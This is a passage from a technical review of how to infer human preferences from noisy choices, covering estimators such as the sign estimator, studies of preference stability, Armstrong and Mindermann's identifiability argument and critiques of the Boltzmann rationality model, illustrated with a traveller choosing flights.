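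Their alternative, the sign estimator, finds the utility function that agrees with as many individual answers as possible. It ignores how large the predicted utility differences are. This works if people's deviations from the average utility are symmetric, so that a deviation of +e is as common as one of −e. Let t be the average utility difference between two options and let F be the logistic function. A pair of people with opposite deviations chooses the first option with an average probability of

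(F(t + e) + F(t − e)) / 2,

which is above one half exactly when t is positive. The majority's choice therefore shows which option is better on average.

The employer's staff violate this assumption, because a minority has a much stronger preference than the majority. The sign estimator's result would match the 53% majority, so it would recommend the flight too. Aouad and colleagues note that no method can recover average utility from such answers for every possible population, so any method needs some assumption about how people differ.

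With d weights and n answers, Aouad and colleagues bound the angle between the estimated and true average weight vectors. Once n is large enough, the angle is at most

C·((d − 1 + log(log(n)/δ)) / n)^(1/3) + √(log(log(n)/δ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The constant C depends on the number of weights and on how people and questions vary. The proof also requires enough questions with nearly equal options and enough people close to the average. Halving the error takes about eight times as many answers, as in Castro and Nowak's result for evenly spread questions. The estimator recovers only the direction of the weights, not their size relative to the noise.

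Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, built by giving a language model survey answers from real people. The simulated people compared pairs of chatbot responses. With 200,000 answers, the estimator reduced the angular error from about 63° to 41° and the share of pairs ranked wrongly from roughly 12% to 8%. The simulated preferences weren't symmetric, so the method tolerated some violation of its main assumption, but 41° is still a large error. A method that sorted people into two, three or five groups did worse, even though it used information about which answers came from the same person.

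### Preferences that change or haven't formed yet

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested how stable preferences are by asking people which of two patients should receive a kidney. One study had 30 participants and another had 82, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the layout changed to make them harder to recognise.

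For pairs that divided participants, 10 to 18% of a person's answers went against that person's usual choice. If everyone had the same rate, a person's two answers to the same question would agree about 70 to 82% of the time, similar to the rate in the studies of gambles and political candidates. For pairs on which almost everyone agreed, 1% or less of the answers in the larger study went against the person's usual choice.

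In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Between 6 and 20% of answers to repeated pairs went against the person's usual choice, with the highest rates for pairs with more tradeoffs. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's 60 answers in each session. Two models of the same person would differ somewhat even if their preferences had not changed, because each is fitted to a small number of noisy answers. The models also agreed less when the sessions were further apart, which is better evidence of change, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

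About 150 people had both unstable answers and unstable models. Models trained on their individual answers had an error rate on new questions 16 percentage points higher than models for the most stable group. A model trained on one session with these people also tended to make more errors over the following sessions. The increase was significant for three of the four sessions used for training.

Other people came to rely on fewer features, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. An assistant should ignore the change if they were tired and follow it otherwise, but the choices look the same in both cases. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend asking people for their reasons too.

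Changing preferences can also cancel the advantage of adaptive questions. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people whose weights changed partway through a questionnaire of up to 50 questions. With five features, a Bayesian adaptive method usually recovered and overtook random questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, it often did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse, because its earlier questions were tailored to the old weights.

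The type of noise also mattered. When the simulated people added a random error to the utility difference, the Bayesian method stayed ahead even with a lot of noise. When they drew slightly different weights for each question, the method rarely did better than random questions. This is probably because random weights add more noise when the options differ more, so the assistant can't get more reliable answers by offering options that are further apart.

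A traveller who rarely flies may not have a settled theta, and may discover it by trying earlier flights. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning to choose well. An observer who assumes only that such people's average regret approaches zero over time can learn which action they prefer in each situation, but cannot in general learn how strongly they prefer it. Guarantees about strength require a stronger assumption, such as logit-type errors.

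### Can behaviour separate preferences from errors?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that more observations can't solve the problem. It describes a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes every bias and mistake. An observer sees only the behaviour. Any reward function fits that behaviour, because one possible planner produces it whatever the person wants.

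Suppose a traveller always accepts prices below $41 and refuses higher ones. The table gives four explanations.

| What the traveller wants | How they choose | When to book the earlier flight |
|---|---|---|
| To arrive earlier, at a value of $41 an hour | They pick what they prefer | If it costs less than $41 |
| To arrive later and pay more | They pick what they like less | If it costs more than $41 |
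| Nothing | They follow a fixed rule | It makes no difference |
| To give exactly these answers | They pick what they prefer | Whenever they would have said yes |

In the logit model, the reversed explanation in the second row corresponds to changing the sign of β and of every weight. The product of β and each weight stays the same, so all the predicted answers do too. Requiring β to be positive is therefore an assumption about people that their choices can't confirm.

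Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The reversed explanation is almost as short as the original, since it needs only two extra minus signs. An explanation without preferences only has to describe the behaviour, whereas a realistic one also has to specify which choices are mistakes. They conclude that choosing the simplest explanation won't identify the realistic one.

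The argument that simplicity cannot rule out the reversed explanation is strong. The claim that realistic explanations are longer is less certain, because a complicated account of someone's wants and biases could still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. Even then, the reversed account would be almost as short.

Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about wants or planning that don't come from observation alone. They add that people already share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about when someone is being irrational.

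### Which assumptions can be tested?

Few people would object to assuming that travellers prefer to pay less. It is harder to choose between two plausible explanations, such as that a traveller values an hour at $31, or that they value it at $41 but underrate travel time. The assumptions that help are often modest, and researchers can check some of them.

One possibility is that errors become rarer as the utility difference between the two options grows. Keswani and colleagues estimated each person's weights from the kidney allocation choices that appeared only once, then used those weights to predict how difficult the repeated choices would be. People were less consistent on the choices predicted to be harder, as they were with gambles.

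Response times allow another check. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the standard random utility and drift-diffusion models always satisfy their condition on response times, so data that clearly break it are evidence against those models. But response times can't rule out the reversed traveller, who could pick the worse option fastest when it is much worse.

A model of errors doesn't have to be exactly right. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that contrived errors in the model can make inference fail badly, but it also gives a condition under which the error in the estimated preferences grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Roughly, once raising a preference parameter has made an option less likely, raising it further must not make that option more likely. Many natural biases satisfy this condition in the paper's experiments.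 Apesteguia and Ballester's gamble violates it, because the chance of gambling falls and then rises as risk aversion increases. The travel questions don't have this problem. With an s of $5, if a model misstates the chance of a yes by five percentage points near theta, its estimate of theta is off by about $1.

Researchers can also study errors in tasks where they know what people want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's argument and points to this approach, which includes calibrating β on known rewards. For example, a researcher can judge a driver's skill by assuming that the driver doesn't want to hit obstacles. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study that infers what professional tennis players believe about their serves by assuming that they want to win. Findings from such tasks, including a calibrated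 β, apply to other tasks only if people make similar errors there.

Some predictions don't require separating preferences from errors. The same review cites proofs that certain predictions about new situations remain identified even when the parameters are only partly identified. The assistant can predict whether the traveller will accept $35 without knowing whether they underrate time, but it needs to know that before booking a $35 upgrade on their behalf.

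### The case against the Boltzmann model

AI researchers usually assume Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). For two options, this is the logit model. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that human errors are more systematic. People's choices depend on how a question is worded and on numbers they have just seen, and many decisions are too complex for anyone to work out the best option. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* adds that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the value of every option exactly, even while choosing randomly among them.

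Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question whether people always have a utility function. People construct preferences from reasons and values, and sometimes can neither rank two options nor call them equally good. Suppose a traveller can't say whether seeing a sick parent an hour sooner is worth $30 or $60, and answers arbitrarily when asked about prices in between. Fitting a logit model to these answers would give a theta of about $45 and a large s, as if the traveller had a definite value but answered carelessly.

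Defenders of the Boltzmann model point out that a single parameter covers everything from random to perfect choice, and that the model extends to demonstrations, spoken instructions and other kinds of feedback. It is also the distribution with the highest entropy that matches certain features of the observed behaviour, so it assumes as little as possible beyond them. It can also be derived by assuming that finding the best option takes effort, so a person stops searching before being sure. These arguments make the model a reasonable default, but they aren't evidence that people's errors follow it.

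Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose resource rationality, which explains mistakes as the result of using limited time and attention sensibly. They suggest that this could avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by restricting the kinds of error a person can plausibly make. It is still what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. They had already considered related ideas, and thought this approach would be extremely difficult to put into practice. They also objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

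Resource rationality also implies that decisions made after longer thought should count for more, but an assistant would have to apply this carefully, because people in both kidney studies were less consistent on questions they took longer to answer. Close questions take longer, which explains part of this, but the link remained in the larger study after Keswani and colleagues allowed for difficulty. A slow answer may therefore mean that the traveller thought hard, or that they still don't know what they want.
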